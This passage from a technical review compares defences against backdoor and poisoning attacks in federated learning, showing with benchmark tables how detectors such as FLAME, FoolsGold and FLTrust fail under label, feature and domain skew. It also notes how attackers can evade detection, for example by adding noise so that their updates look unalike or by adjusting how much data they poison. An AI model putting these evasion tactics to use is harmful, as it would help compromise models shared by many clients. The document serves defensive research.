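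That guarantee is much weaker when the data are skewed. In the population of twenty, the smallest ball around the honest clients has its centre at (5,0) and a radius of 5. The attackers at (8,3) are only 4.2 from the centre, so a server that output their update would meet even the strict requirement.

### The assumptions that remain in 2026

Recent theory has weakened the assumptions about honest clients but has not eliminated them. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), which is about finding faster training methods, still assumes (G,B)-bounded heterogeneity and has the same breakdown point.

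*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) requires a limit on the honest clients' dissimilarity only at the starting model, instead of at every possible model. This is easier to satisfy, but the final error still depends on that limit, and attackers must still make up less than half of the clients.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) calculates G and B for regression problems instead of assuming them. In linear regression, G² depends on how much the clients' true parameters differ, plus sampling noise. B² comes only from sampling and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, κB² becomes small for any fixed κ, so the extra restriction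 on attackers disappears, leaving only f < n/2. More data does not remove the error caused by differences in the clients' true parameters.

This is compatible with the breakdown theorem, whose proof needs some clients with steep losses and some with nearly flat ones. Toso and colleagues exclude that mix by assuming that every honest client's inputs vary equally in all directions, which gives all the clients' losses the same curvature. Clients with images of different classes would generally violate this assumption. The analysis also requires new examples in every round. Toso and colleagues leave training on a fixed local dataset, the usual situation for a hospital or a phone, to future work.

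## Nine detectors under label, feature and quantity skew

The breakdown theorem covers the worst set of clients a server could face, but ordinary skewed data may be much easier to handle. Ye and colleagues tested nine detectors on ordinary skew, using the same datasets and the same attack for each.

Four of their six datasets are image collections that they divided among clients themselves: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (as many photos, but in 100 classes), CINIC-10 (ten classes and 4.5 times as many photos as CIFAR-10) and EMNIST. For each of these they compared IID data with six skewed partitions:

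- two or three classes per client
- Dir(0.1) or Dir(0.5)
- added noise, Gau(0.1)
- unequal dataset sizes, qDir(0.5)

The other two datasets, the FEMNIST handwriting and the loan applications from 51 states, come with natural differences between clients.

By default, 30% of the clients were attackers, and each poisoned 20% of its data. Each round included 25 of the 100 clients, 7.5 of them attackers on average. The attackers used a distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among them, as in Fedward's tests. Ye and colleagues chose this fairly simple attack because, they argued, a detector that cannot stop it will do even worse against advanced ones. However, a detector that stops this attack may still miss others.

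A defence counted as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20% and lowered main-task accuracy by at most 3 percentage points compared with plain averaging. This definition sets no limit on the false positive rate. A detector that discarded half of the honest clients in every round could still pass if training on the other half produced a nearly equally accurate model.

### Which detectors failed, and where

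The table shows how the detectors did on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Label skew | Noise | Unequal sizes | Attack success where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Fails at Dir(0.1) | Works | Weakened, but still catches attackers | 91.87% |
| FreqFed | Fails at Dir(0.1) | Works | Weakened | 93.45% at Dir(0.1) |
| FLDetector | Fails at Dir(0.1) | Works | Works | 96.3% |
| FLShield | Fails at Dir(0.1) and with two classes per client | Works | Works | Above 93% |
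| FoolsGold | Fails | Works | Works | Above 92% |
| CrowdGuard | Fails | Works | Fails | Above 90% |
| FL-Defender | Fails | Fails | Fails | Above 95% under label skew |
| FLTrust | Fails | Fails | Fails | Above 92% |
| Multi-metrics | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Generally above 90% |

Label skew does by far the most damage, and even the four best detectors fail at Dir(0.1). When they fail, they fail almost completely.

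Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by its detection rate, not by attack success. FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can start, and by then the model has learned the backdoor, which fades only slowly.

A detection rate above 95% was generally enough for success on CIFAR-10. At 95%, at least one attacker still gets through in nearly a third of rounds, so the model can evidently tolerate an occasional miss. FLTrust caught only 45% to 55% of attackers and missed about four in the average round.

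Ye and colleagues varied the skew in small steps, from Dir(1.0) to Dir(0.1) and from ten classes per client to one, to find where the better detectors stop working. They report that on CIFAR-10, FLAME becomes ineffective beyond Dir(0.4) and one class per client. The second limit presumably includes one class itself, since no client can have fewer. Dir(0.4) is only slightly more skewed than the Dir(0.5) they call moderate.

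### Why comparisons between clients fail

FLAME, FreqFed, Multi-metrics and FL-Defender all start by measuring how far apart the clients are. Label skew spreads out both the honest clients and the attackers, because the attackers have different mixes of classes too. The attackers then form a less distinct group.

FLAME can handle some skew. It uses HDBSCAN to find a dense majority cluster and treats clients that are hard to fit into that cluster as attackers. This caught the attackers at Dir(0.5), even though the boundary between them and the honest clients was blurred. At Dir(0.1), some honest clients were about as far from one another as from the attackers.

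FreqFed clusters clients in the same way but first applies a discrete cosine transform, which splits each update into slow and fast variations (low and high frequencies). A backdoor ties one pattern to one answer, which shifts the update towards certain frequencies. But strong label skew and unequal dataset sizes can change the frequencies more than the backdoor does.

Multi-metrics adds up each client's distances to all the others, which discards the information about which clients are close together. In the population of twenty clients, the total distance is 104.2 for each of the 9 honest clients at the origin, 104.4 for each of the 7 at (10,0) and 102.1 for each attacker, so the attackers look the most typical. Multi-metrics then selects a fixed number of clients by their scores, and Ye and colleagues see no good way to choose that number.

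FL-Defender compares only the last layer, where label skew has its strongest effect. It also treats the median of each coordinate as an honest reference, although the medians of different coordinates can come from different clients, including attackers. With noise or unequal dataset sizes, the attackers were clearly separate from the honest clients, but FL-Defender still failed because it measured them against the wrong reference. It lowered the attack success rate by only 14% to 23%.

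### Why references and predictions fail

FLTrust trains a model on a small, clean dataset at the server and compares each client's update with the server's update. If an honest client's data differ from the server's, its update looks suspicious. The server can avoid this only if its data resemble every honest client's, which is impossible when clients hold different classes.

FLDetector bases its predictions for every client on a single estimate derived from the global model. Under strong label skew, the global model represents some clients poorly, so the predictions for honest clients become less accurate and those clients look as erratic as attackers.

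CrowdGuard and FLShield have other clients test each model on their own data. CrowdGuard examines the activations in the model's hidden layers. An honest client with mostly cat photos produces a model that tends to predict "cat", and to a client without cat photos this looks much like a backdoored model that favours the attacker's label. Honest models trained on few examples also overfit and behave differently from one another, which explains why CrowdGuard fails when clients' datasets differ in size.

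FLShield measures how much a client's training improved the model on each class. The poisoned models scored lower because they classified ordinary images less accurately. The method still works with mild label skew, but an honest client with data from only two classes makes the model worse on the other eight, and its scores fall to the attackers' level.

### Two classes per client and Dir(0.1)

FLAME handled two classes per client but not Dir(0.1), although both are severe label skew. One possible reason is that Dir(α), as Ye and colleagues use it, also makes dataset sizes unequal, whereas the two-class split gives all clients about the same amount of data.

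The quantity-skew experiment tests one part of this explanation, the unequal dataset sizes. Sizes vary more at qDir(0.5), where their standard deviation is about 139% of the average, than at Dir(0.1), where it is about 95%. FLAME still had a high detection rate at qDir(0.5), so unequal sizes alone cannot explain its failure at Dir(0.1).

Unequal dataset sizes may still contribute to the detectors' failures under label skew. An attacker with a small dataset has few poisoned images, so its update contains less of the backdoor, and Ye and colleagues found that such attackers' updates were close to those of honest clients. Label skew could then hide these attackers completely. A cleaner test would give clients the class mixes of Dir(0.1) but equal amounts of data.

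Another possible reason is that two classes per client is a very regular skew. As Ye and colleagues describe it, FLAME compares each client's whole list of distances to the others. Suppose a round has 17 honest clients whose updates are all at right angles to one another, and 8 attackers who send identical updates at right angles to the honest ones. The cosine distance between two honest clients is 1, the same as between an honest client and an attacker. But the lists of two honest clients differ in only two places and are 1.4 apart, while those of an honest client and an attacker differ in nine places and are 3 apart. The honest clients form a cluster because each is equally unlike everyone else, as in FedGraph's example.

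Two classes per client comes closer to this pattern than Dir(0.1), which makes some honest clients nearly identical to several others and leaves some with no close match. But this can only be part of the explanation, because one class per client is just as regular and FLAME failed there.

### Noise, handwriting and harder tasks

The detectors' results with added noise were nearly the same as with IID data. This is a mild test, however, since noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 leaves the images easy to recognise.

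Most detectors also succeeded on the FEMNIST handwriting data. Ye and colleagues think this is probably because the task is simple, and they say their two tests of feature skew are far from sufficient for real conditions. They did not test domain skew.

On the loan data, the ranking reversed: FL-Defender and FoolsGold, which had failed under every kind of label skew, succeeded, and all the other detectors, including FLAME, failed. FL-Defender and FoolsGold use only the last layer. Loan outcomes occur in similar proportions in all the states, so the backdoor was the main cause of differences between clients' last layers. A server's operator therefore cannot choose a detector by its average performance without knowing how the clients differ.

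Harder tasks caused failures even without skew. On CINIC-10, nearly all the detectors failed in nearly all settings, and FLShield failed even with IID data. Failures also increased when Ye and colleagues replaced the 18-layer network they used for CIFAR-10 with 34- and 50-layer versions. They suggest that honest clients' updates point in less consistent directions when the task is harder, which has much the same effect as skew.

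### Weaker poisoning is harder to detect

When a detector is in place, poisoning more data can make an attack less effective. Ye and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the attackers' data from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate generally fell as the share rose, because more heavily poisoned updates were easier to recognise. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed completely when attackers poisoned 20% of their data but stopped the attack at 40% and 50%.

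The attackers' training time had a similar effect. Each pass through the local data moves an attacker's model further from the global one. With two classes per client, FLAME succeeded when attackers made three, six or nine passes but failed when they made one. Attackers made three passes in the main tests, so FLAME's success there depended on a setting that the attacker controls.

Multi-metrics, FLTrust, FL-Defender and CrowdGuard did badly at every level of poisoning. For these detectors, the differences caused by skew were much larger than any the attackers added.

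### FoolsGold and clients with a single class

FoolsGold reverses the usual logic by suspecting clients that are too similar. It was designed to catch attackers who use many clients for the same purpose. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it assumes honest data are non-IID and manipulated data are IID. Honest clients should then differ from one another, while the attackers look alike.

In FoolsGold, the server compares the clients' last-layer updates, accumulated over several rounds, and gives less weight to any client that closely resembles another. In the population of twenty, every client has near-identical neighbours, so FoolsGold would treat them all as suspected attackers. Label skew should help by making honest clients more varied, but in Ye and colleagues' main tests the attackers also had different mixes of classes, which made their last layers differ and hid their common purpose.

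Ye and colleagues then tried an extreme case in which each honest client had images of only one CIFAR-10 class. The attackers used the method from *Attack of the Tails*, giving false labels to unusual images that honest clients rarely have. An honest client with only frog images gives them all one label, just as an attacker gives one label to its unusual images. No other client has the data to check whether either label is right, so Ye and colleagues describe the two behaviors as fundamentally indistinguishable.

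FoolsGold was the only detector that stopped this attack. The attackers' images all came from the same distribution, so their updates were very similar, while the honest clients' updates varied widely. So "indistinguishable" is too strong a word for the updates as a group, even if it is true of any one client's labels.

FoolsGold's success is also a little surprising, because with ten classes and about 17 honest clients in a round, most honest clients would share a class with at least one other. The result suggests that even these clients were less alike than the attackers were.

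FLDetector and FLShield mistook attackers for honest clients and honest clients for attackers. The honest clients' updates were scattered, while the attackers' updates all pointed in the same direction, so the global model learned more from the attackers. FLDetector could then predict the attackers' updates better than the honest ones, and the attackers' models also scored better on FLShield's measure.

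Ye and colleagues warn against relying on FoolsGold. Attackers can avoid looking alike by adding random noise to their updates or by training with an extra term that keeps the updates apart. This is much easier than making a backdoor resemble honest training, because it requires no knowledge of the honest clients.

### A pessimistic conclusion and a recommendation

Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting attackers before averaging cannot reliably stop backdoors, and they expect better detectors to bring only marginal gains. Their reasons are that skew can affect an update more than a backdoor does, that a few passes of training leave only a weak trace of the attack, and that a single missed update can carry the backdoor to every client in the next round.

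The paper's results weaken the last reason, since detectors with detection rates just above 95% must have missed attackers regularly and still succeeded. The first reason is better supported, at least for severe label skew. The claim that every detector must fail at some level of skew is based mainly on the single-class case, where FoolsGold did not fail.

They nevertheless recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where differences between clients are fairly mild. This is consistent with the pessimism, because all three worked at Dir(0.5) on CIFAR-10. But the advice is hard to apply, because a server that cannot see the clients' data does not know how skewed it is. FLAME's limit of about Dir(0.4) also applies to only one dataset and one strength of poisoning, and there may be no safe level of skew on CINIC-10.

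Ye and colleagues attribute the three detectors' better performance to their components. For example, they favour HDBSCAN over other clustering methods, and full lists of distances over sums. FLAME and FreqFed differ mainly in whether they transform the updates first, so comparing them gives a fairly clear test of that step. Most of the other detectors differ in several components at once, so we cannot tell from their results which component made the difference.

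They also suggest letting each client keep a personal version of the model. Clients can share only some of the parameters, or fine-tune the shared model on their own data to gradually remove the backdoor. Neither method requires the server to identify the attackers.

### A benchmark with more attacks and less skew

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a broader comparison of 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested only one kind of skew, Dir(0.5), with all clients taking part in every round. The defences include some of the same detectors, as well as robust averaging rules and DeepSight, a clustering detector designed to avoid discarding honest clients.

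The table gives results on MNIST as percentages, averaged over seven attacks that poison the training data, most of them backdoors. Clients made several training steps per round.

| Defence | Attack success, IID | Attack success, Dir(0.5) | Main-task accuracy, Dir(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.9 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Auror | 19.1 | 68.4 | 84.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0 | 54.6 | 94.8 |
| DeepSight | 23.5 | 54.0 | 96.6 |
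| FLAME | 6.3 | 40.3 | 96.8 |
| FoolsGold | 76.0 | 35.5 | 24.8 |
| FLTrust | 21.0 | 13.8 | 91.9 |

Without a defence, the attacks were less successful on skewed data than on IID data, but under Auror, Multi-Krum, DeepSight and FLAME they were much more successful on skewed data. The skew therefore made these defences worse at stopping the attacks, rather than making the attacks themselves stronger.

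FoolsGold improved with skew, as expected from its design, but the model classified only a quarter of ordinary images correctly. Its low attack success rate is therefore little evidence that the defense worked.

FLAME did worse here than in Ye and colleagues' tests, where it succeeded at Dir(0.5) on the harder CIFAR-10 images. One likely reason is the choice of attack. Averaged over all the defences, the distributed backdoor succeeded 35.7% of the time on skewed MNIST data, compared with 90.2% when every attacker used the whole trigger. Ye and colleagues' main tests used only the distributed backdoor, so FLAME's successes there may not carry over to other attacks.

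The results for FLTrust differ even more. It is one of the worst detectors in Ye and colleagues' results and the best defence in Zhang and colleagues' table. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the server having data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is a generous assumption. Ye and colleagues treat FLTrust as a detector with a distance threshold and count how many attackers it discards. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a server that ignores clients whose updates point away from its own, gives the rest more weight the more closely their updates align with its own, and scales all updates to the same length. An attacker who gets a tiny weight may do little harm but still counts as a miss when FLTrust is scored as a detector.

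Untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern when clients take one training step per round. Averaged over eight attacks, accuracy under FLAME fell from 74.6% with IID data to 51.7% at Dir(0.5), barely above the 51.1% for plain averaging. Auror fell from 65.9% to 28.7%, far below plain averaging, while FLTrust fell only from 75.4% to 69.3%. When clients took several steps per round, FLAME kept most of its advantage over plain averaging, at 68.0% to 56.8%. *Robust Adversarial Defenses in Federated Learning* also reports that differences between clients make it harder to defend against untargeted attacks while keeping the model accurate.

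Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data. This conclusion is stronger than it may seem, because Dir(0.5) is the mildest Dirichlet skew in Ye and colleagues' main tests.

### Most defence papers test one or two kinds of skew

Papers on several of these detectors claim that they handle skewed data. *CrowdGuard* (2022) reports that its method identifies poisoned updates even in non-IID scenarios. *Multi Metrics Adaptively Identifies Backdoors in Federated Learning* (2023) presents its method as an alternative to defences that fail when data are highly non-IID. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that FLAME makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

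Part of the explanation is that "non-IID" usually meant one or two particular partitions. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, list the partitions that the papers on eleven earlier defences used:

| Partition | Defences tested on it |
|---|---|
| A main class for each client | FLTrust, FLGuard, FLAME, FreqFed, FLDetector, CrowdGuard, FLShield, AGSD |
| Dirichlet label skew | FLIP, MESAS, CrowdGuard, FLShield |
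| A fixed number of classes per client | FLARE, MESAS, AGSD |
| Noise | None |
| Unequal dataset sizes | None |

Seven of the defences appear once and four appear twice. All three partitions they used are forms of label skew. The list leaves out natural differences, such as those between the Reddit users in FLAME's tests, so it somewhat understates what the papers covered. *Buffer is All You Need* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of eight defences, all of which are among these eleven.

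The most popular partition is also one of the easiest, at least in its mild form. In their paper on GeminiGuard, a new defence, Lyu and colleagues measured attack success on CIFAR-10 using the same distributed backdoor as Ye and colleagues. In the main-class column, 30% of each class's images went to the clients with that main class. The figures are percentages.

| Detector | IID | Main class | Dir(0.3) | Two classes | Noise | Unequal sizes |
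|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 3.6 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 19.2 |
| FLTrust | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| FLDetector | 1.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 26.9 | 10.5 | 33.3 |
| FreqFed | 3.1 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 71.7 | 10.2 | 71.4 |

FreqFed would appear to succeed if a paper tested it only on the main-class partition, but to fail if the paper used two classes per client.

These figures are mostly far lower than Ye and colleagues' and sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion. FLAME's 10.3% at Dir(0.3) would count as a success by their 20% limit, although they found that it stopped working at around Dir(0.4). Attackers in the GeminiGuard tests poisoned 50% of their data instead of 20%, which made the attack easier to detect in one respect, and they made up 20% of clients instead of 30%. Neither difference explains why FreqFed failed with two classes per client in these tests but succeeded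 in Ye and colleagues'. The GeminiGuard tests also used a larger network and only ten clients per round, which may have made the honest clients harder to group.

Results can differ even when the reported settings match. With two classes per client, the attack success rate against FLDetector is 26.9% in the GeminiGuard paper and 15.5% in the paper on FLBuff, another new defence. Lyu and colleagues wrote both papers and list the same dataset, network, attack, and shares of attackers and poisoned data. By the 20% limit, FLDetector fails in the first paper but succeeds in the second. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, also finds significant inconsistencies between studies in this field.

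GeminiGuard and FLBuff both kept attack success below 1.5% in their main tests on all five kinds of skew. The papers measure attack success and main-task accuracy, but not how many honest clients lose influence. Both methods still favor clients that are close to many others.

FLBuff has each client pick the nearest half of the others, then gives the most weight to the clients picked most often. In the population of twenty, if each client picks its ten nearest neighbours, an attacker is picked 14.5 times on average, an honest client at (10,0) 10 times, and one at the origin 8 times. FLBuff's weights grow exponentially with these counts, so the four attackers would get about 98% of the total weight. To prevent this, FLBuff first trains a network to move honest and poisoned updates apart, using labelled examples from IID clients and a single type of backdoor. Its success on skewed data depends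 on how well the network separates updates from clients unlike those in the examples.

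## Clients whose images come from different sources

Two clients may both have pictures of giraffes, one with photographs and the other with pencil sketches. This kind of difference is called domain skew, and Ye and colleagues did not test it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration*, explain that a model trained on the sketches may learn to recognise a "sketch giraffe" instead of a giraffe. Averaging such models weakens the shared one even if every client is honest. *Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew* (2024) adds that the shared model can perform much better on some sources than on others.

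*DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing defences stop backdoors under domain skew, and proposed a defence that does not try to detect attackers.

### Four kinds of digit

The first dataset, Digits, combines four sources: scanned handwriting (MNIST and USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and computer-generated digits (SYN). Each source supplied images to five of the 20 clients, and two of those five were attackers.

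All clients took part in each of 200 rounds, and the attackers were active in the last 100. They poisoned half of their images by adding a trigger and assigning the label "0". In the main attack, every attacker used the whole trigger. Tan and colleagues also applied Dir(0.5) label skew, so the results do not show the effect of domain skew alone.

Any detector that trusts a cluster because of its size will have difficulty with this population. With β = 0.4, the largest-cluster rule needs s above 0.67, but each source has only three of the 12 honest clients, so s could be as low as 0.25. If the eight attackers form one cluster, they far outnumber the three honest clients from any source. If the clients instead cluster by source, every cluster contains three honest clients and two attackers. A server that accepts or rejects whole clusters will then have 40% attackers among the clients it accepts,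 whichever clusters it chooses.

The problem can also arise when the groups are unequal. Wang and colleagues use a common uneven division of Digits, with 3, 6, 6 and 5 clients from the four sources and no attackers. No source has more than 30% of the clients.

The table gives attack success and main-task accuracy in percent, with the lowest and highest figures for any source in brackets. It includes three defences not described so far. Snowball counts a vote from each update for its nearest neighbours, MASA tests how each model responds to unlearning, and Lockdown confines each client's training to part of the network.

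| Defence | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.39 (98.9–99.8) | 81.99 (44.6–97.8) |
| Multi-Krum | 98.59 (94.9–99.8) | 77.43 (30.5–98.8) |
| Snowball | 98.47 (97.3–99.7) | 79.86 (42.2–98.0) |
| FLAME | 95.87 (87.7–99.4) | 76.15 (43.9–98.4) |
| FoolsGold | 80.61 (62.5–96.1) | 60.71 (33.6–79.1) |
| MASA | 34.94 (13.4–71.9) | 62.20 (30.7–88.5) |
| Multi-metrics | 33.42 (3.1–53.9) | 79.19 (38.3–98.4) |
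| Lockdown | 32.10 (4.3–71.8) | 53.61 (22.9–75.4) |
| DoBlock | 0.72 (0.1–1.9) | 90.19 (72.3–98.2) |

None of the existing defences would pass Ye and colleagues' test, which requires attack success below 20% and an accuracy loss of at most 3 percentage points. Multi-Krum, Snowball and FLAME barely hindered the attack. FoolsGold, MASA and Lockdown hindered it more, but their models were 20 to 28 percentage points less accurate than those trained with plain averaging. The attack may have succeeded less often partly because these models learned less of everything.

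Multi-metrics' result is more impressive because it lost only 2.8 points of accuracy. But its average combines very different results across sources. The trigger worked on 3.1% of MNIST images, 25.2% of USPS images and more than half of the SVHN and synthetic images. These figures are all for the same shared model, so a server that checked for the backdoor using only MNIST images would wrongly conclude that the detector had worked.

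A high attack success rate can also be misleading. Under FLTrust, attack success was 100%, but accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.9%. A model that labels nearly every image "0", with or without the trigger, would produce similar results.

The accuracy gap between sources existed even without a defence. Plain averaging reached 97.8% on MNIST but 44.6% on the synthetic digits, which had the lowest accuracy in every row of the table. The attack hardly affected plain averaging's overall accuracy, which was 82.06% without it.

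The main tables do not include the same experiment with images from a single source, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to domain skew. The closest comparison is Zhang and colleagues' benchmark on MNIST alone, also with Dir(0.5), where attack success under FLAME averaged 40.3%. That is far below 95.87%, but the attacks and other settings differed too.

### Sketches and photographs

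Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on PACS, which has photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They replaced the small network they had used for digits with an 18-layer one. The table gives average attack success and the accuracy on each source, in percent.

| Defence | Attack success | Paintings | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
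| Plain averaging | 100 | 75.8 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 88.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 100 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 97.4 | 52.6 |
| FLAME | 100 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 |
| Multi-metrics | 99.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 96.0 | 83.1 |
| FoolsGold | 48.2 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 68.9 |
| MASA | 12.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 97.7 | 59.3 |
| DoBlock | 2.2 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 88.2 |

Multi-metrics, which had the best though uneven results on Digits, was useless here. MASA did much better here than on Digits, but its mean accuracy was still 8 points lower than that of plain averaging.

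The paper's main results do not include detection rates or false positive rates, and attack success does not show which honest clients a detector discarded. Accuracy on each source suggests which ones they were. Compared with plain averaging, FLAME raised accuracy by 9 points on photos and 14 on paintings but lowered it by 47 on sketches, and Multi-Krum shows the same pattern. Both methods would produce this pattern if they regularly discarded honest clients with sketches, which lack the colour and texture of the other pictures, and kept attackers from other sources.

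FLAME's clipping and noise are a less likely explanation, because they would not normally improve accuracy on photos and Multi-Krum doesn't use them. Only a count of the discarded clients could confirm the more likely explanation.

Tan and colleagues also tested their own method, DoBlock, on three other datasets: VLCS, Office-Caltech10 and DomainNet. They report attack success below 2.5% on all five datasets. This limit applies to the averages, since attack success against DoBlock on the PACS paintings was 6.4%.

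### Why earlier tests found little effect

Ye and colleagues found that noise and differences in handwriting hardly affected most detectors, but the differences they tested were much milder than the ones that led to these failures. They chose to exclude clients whose data have the same labels but different features, which they consider typical of vertical federated learning, where participants hold different information about the same people. Tan and colleagues tested this case in ordinary federated learning.

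The distinction is partly one of degree, because noise and handwriting also change how a class looks. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) represents each client's data by its average position in a simplified feature space and measures the greatest distance between any two clients. The distance was 0.577 with IID data, 7.435 when one client had corrupted data, and 15.060 when all clients had distortions of varying strength. Widespread feature skew can thus separate clients about twice as far as a single corrupted dataset does. These are distances between clients' data, and distances between their updates may behave differently.

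Clients in Ye and colleagues' handwriting test also differed less than individual writers do, because they divided the writers at random among the clients and each client had images from many people. If they used about 3,600 writers and their usual 100 clients, each client had about 36 writers, and random differences in average style between clients would be about a sixth as large as those between individual writers.

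Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective*, treated 3,597 writers in the same handwriting collection as separate clients. Each round included 100 clients, and 20% of clients were attackers. The distributed backdoor, which Ye and colleagues also used, succeeded 99.7% of the time under FLAME and 96.7% with plain averaging. FLAME also lowered main-task accuracy from 83.1% to 74.7%.

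Even ordinary handwriting can therefore cause problems when each client represents one person. But writers also differ in how much they wrote and which characters they used, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of style.

The type of attack also matters. Tan and colleagues repeated their tests with the distributed backdoor, and the table compares its success rate in percent with that of the whole trigger.

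| Defence | Digits, whole | Digits, distributed | PACS, whole | PACS, distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 98.5 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 98.6 | 87.8 | 100 | 93.1 |
| FLAME | 95.9 | 94.3 | 100 | 7.0 |
| FoolsGold | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 20.8 |
| Multi-metrics | 33.4 | 1.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

Some detectors still stop some attacks under domain skew. FLAME largely stopped the distributed backdoor on PACS, although its accuracy was 4.4 points below plain averaging. Multi-metrics stopped the same attack on Digits and lost only 2.9 points, so it would pass Ye and colleagues' test there.

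FLAME's 94.3% on Digits comes from the setup closest to Ye and colleagues' experiments, but other settings still differ. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, 40% of clients were attackers instead of 30%, and the attackers poisoned 50% of their data instead of 20%. All 20 clients took part in every round, whereas Ye and colleagues drew 25 from 100, and the networks were different too. Neither group increased the difference between sources step by step while keeping everything else fixed, so their results don't show at what point feature skew becomes dangerous.

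### Honest writers discarded

Qin and colleagues do report how many honest updates each method discarded. They count honest updates as positives, so what they call the false negative rate is the false positive rate as defined here. The figures below are for individual writers and the whole trigger:

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.8% | 27.0% | 99.98% |
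| Snowball | 100% | 37.5% | 1.24% |

Krum did worse than random selection. These rates imply that it kept 78 of the 100 updates in a round. Discarding 22 at random would have removed 22% of the attackers, but Krum removed almost none of them and more than a quarter of the honest writers.

Snowball, which Qin and colleagues designed, caught every attacker but discarded even more honest writers, because it is set to accept only half of the updates. With 80 honest writers and 20 attackers in an average round, it must discard at least 30 honest writers (37.5%), however well it distinguishes them from attackers. Its main-task accuracy was only 0.6 points below that of plain averaging, probably because thousands of other writers supplied similar examples. The overall rate does not show whether Snowball kept discarding the same unusual writers.

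In the Digits experiment, however, Snowball let almost the whole attack through. It first accepts the few updates with the most votes, and a neural network then adds others whose differences from the accepted ones resemble those it was trained on. The vote relies on honest updates having more honest neighbours than malicious updates have malicious ones.

With four sources, this can easily fail. If updates from different sources are far apart, an honest client may get only three votes, one from itself and two from the other honest clients with the same kind of image. If the shared trigger makes the eight attackers' updates similar, each attacker can get eight votes. Snowball would then start from attackers and look for more updates like theirs. Tan and colleagues did not publish the votes, so this explanation is possible but unconfirmed.

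Attackers can also resemble one honest group while another honest group looks quite different. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025) gives an example with coloured digits. One group of honest clients has uniformly green digits and another has uniformly purple ones, while the backdoored clients have green digits whose brightness depends on the digit. The backdoored clients' images look far more like the honest green ones than the purple ones do. Similarly, the attackers in the population of twenty are nearest to the smaller honest group.

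*FedEDAuth* (2026), a detector for systems that recognise counterfeit computer chips, compares how clients' examples are distributed after a network has converted them into features. Among 50 clients, it caught every poisoned one and discarded no honest ones. But the paper leaves more difficult differences between clients' data to future work, so this result does not show that the method can handle domain skew.

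### DoBlock: share the style, keep the classifier

DoBlock does not try to identify attackers. Tan and colleagues first tested which part of a backdoor attack makes it work. On Digits, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time when they added the trigger without changing any labels, 10.2% when they changed labels without adding the trigger, and 99.4% when they did both. A backdoor therefore depends on the model learning to connect the trigger with the false label, and plain averaging spreads this connection to every client.

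To prevent this, each client keeps a private classifier, the network that assigns labels to images. Clients share only a small network called a domain infuser, which adapts the style of an image. A training round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current infuser to every client.
2. The client trains the infuser while keeping its classifier fixed. The infuser estimates which source an image comes from, then scales and shifts the image's features to adjust properties such as brightness, contrast and texture. The training favours adapted images that the private classifier labels correctly, as well as correct estimates of the source.
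3. The client then keeps the infuser fixed and trains its classifier on the original images. With a probability of one half, each training step also uses the adapted versions.
4. The client sends back only the infuser, and the server averages the infusers, weighting each by the client's amount of data.

To classify a new image, a client passes it through the shared infuser and then its own classifier. An attacker can still plant a backdoor in its own classifier, but no other client uses that classifier. Sharing the infuser but not the classifiers is a form of the partial sharing that Ye and colleagues recommend.

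The low attack success rate is therefore less surprising than it looks in comparison with the other defences, because a client that trained entirely alone would also be safe from other clients' backdoors. The main tables don't show whether sharing the infuser makes clients more accurate than training alone, which is the harder question.

Other results suggest that the private classifiers account for much of DoBlock's accuracy. Without the source estimate and the style adjustment, DoBlock still reached 87.4% on Digits, compared with 90.2% for the full method and 82.0% for plain averaging. This reduced version still shared some layers. A private classifier's task is also easier, since it covers only its own client's kind of image, while a shared model has to cover all four.

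In the most extreme test, with only one honest client per source, DoBlock's accuracy on Digits was 91.2%, slightly higher than with three. This shows that DoBlock can work without an honest majority, but it also makes it harder to tell how much honest clients gain from one another. The attackers' infusers may also have helped, if part of the attackers' data was still clean.

Tan and colleagues say the infuser cannot learn the harmful connection because it is small and deals with style, but this is not a proof. An attacker also trains its infuser on poisoned images, and the infuser changes the input to every honest classifier. It could in principle learn to turn the trigger into something that looks like a zero. DoBlock kept average attack success below 2.5% against all eight attacks in the paper, but these were existing attacks, and none was designed to exploit the infuser.

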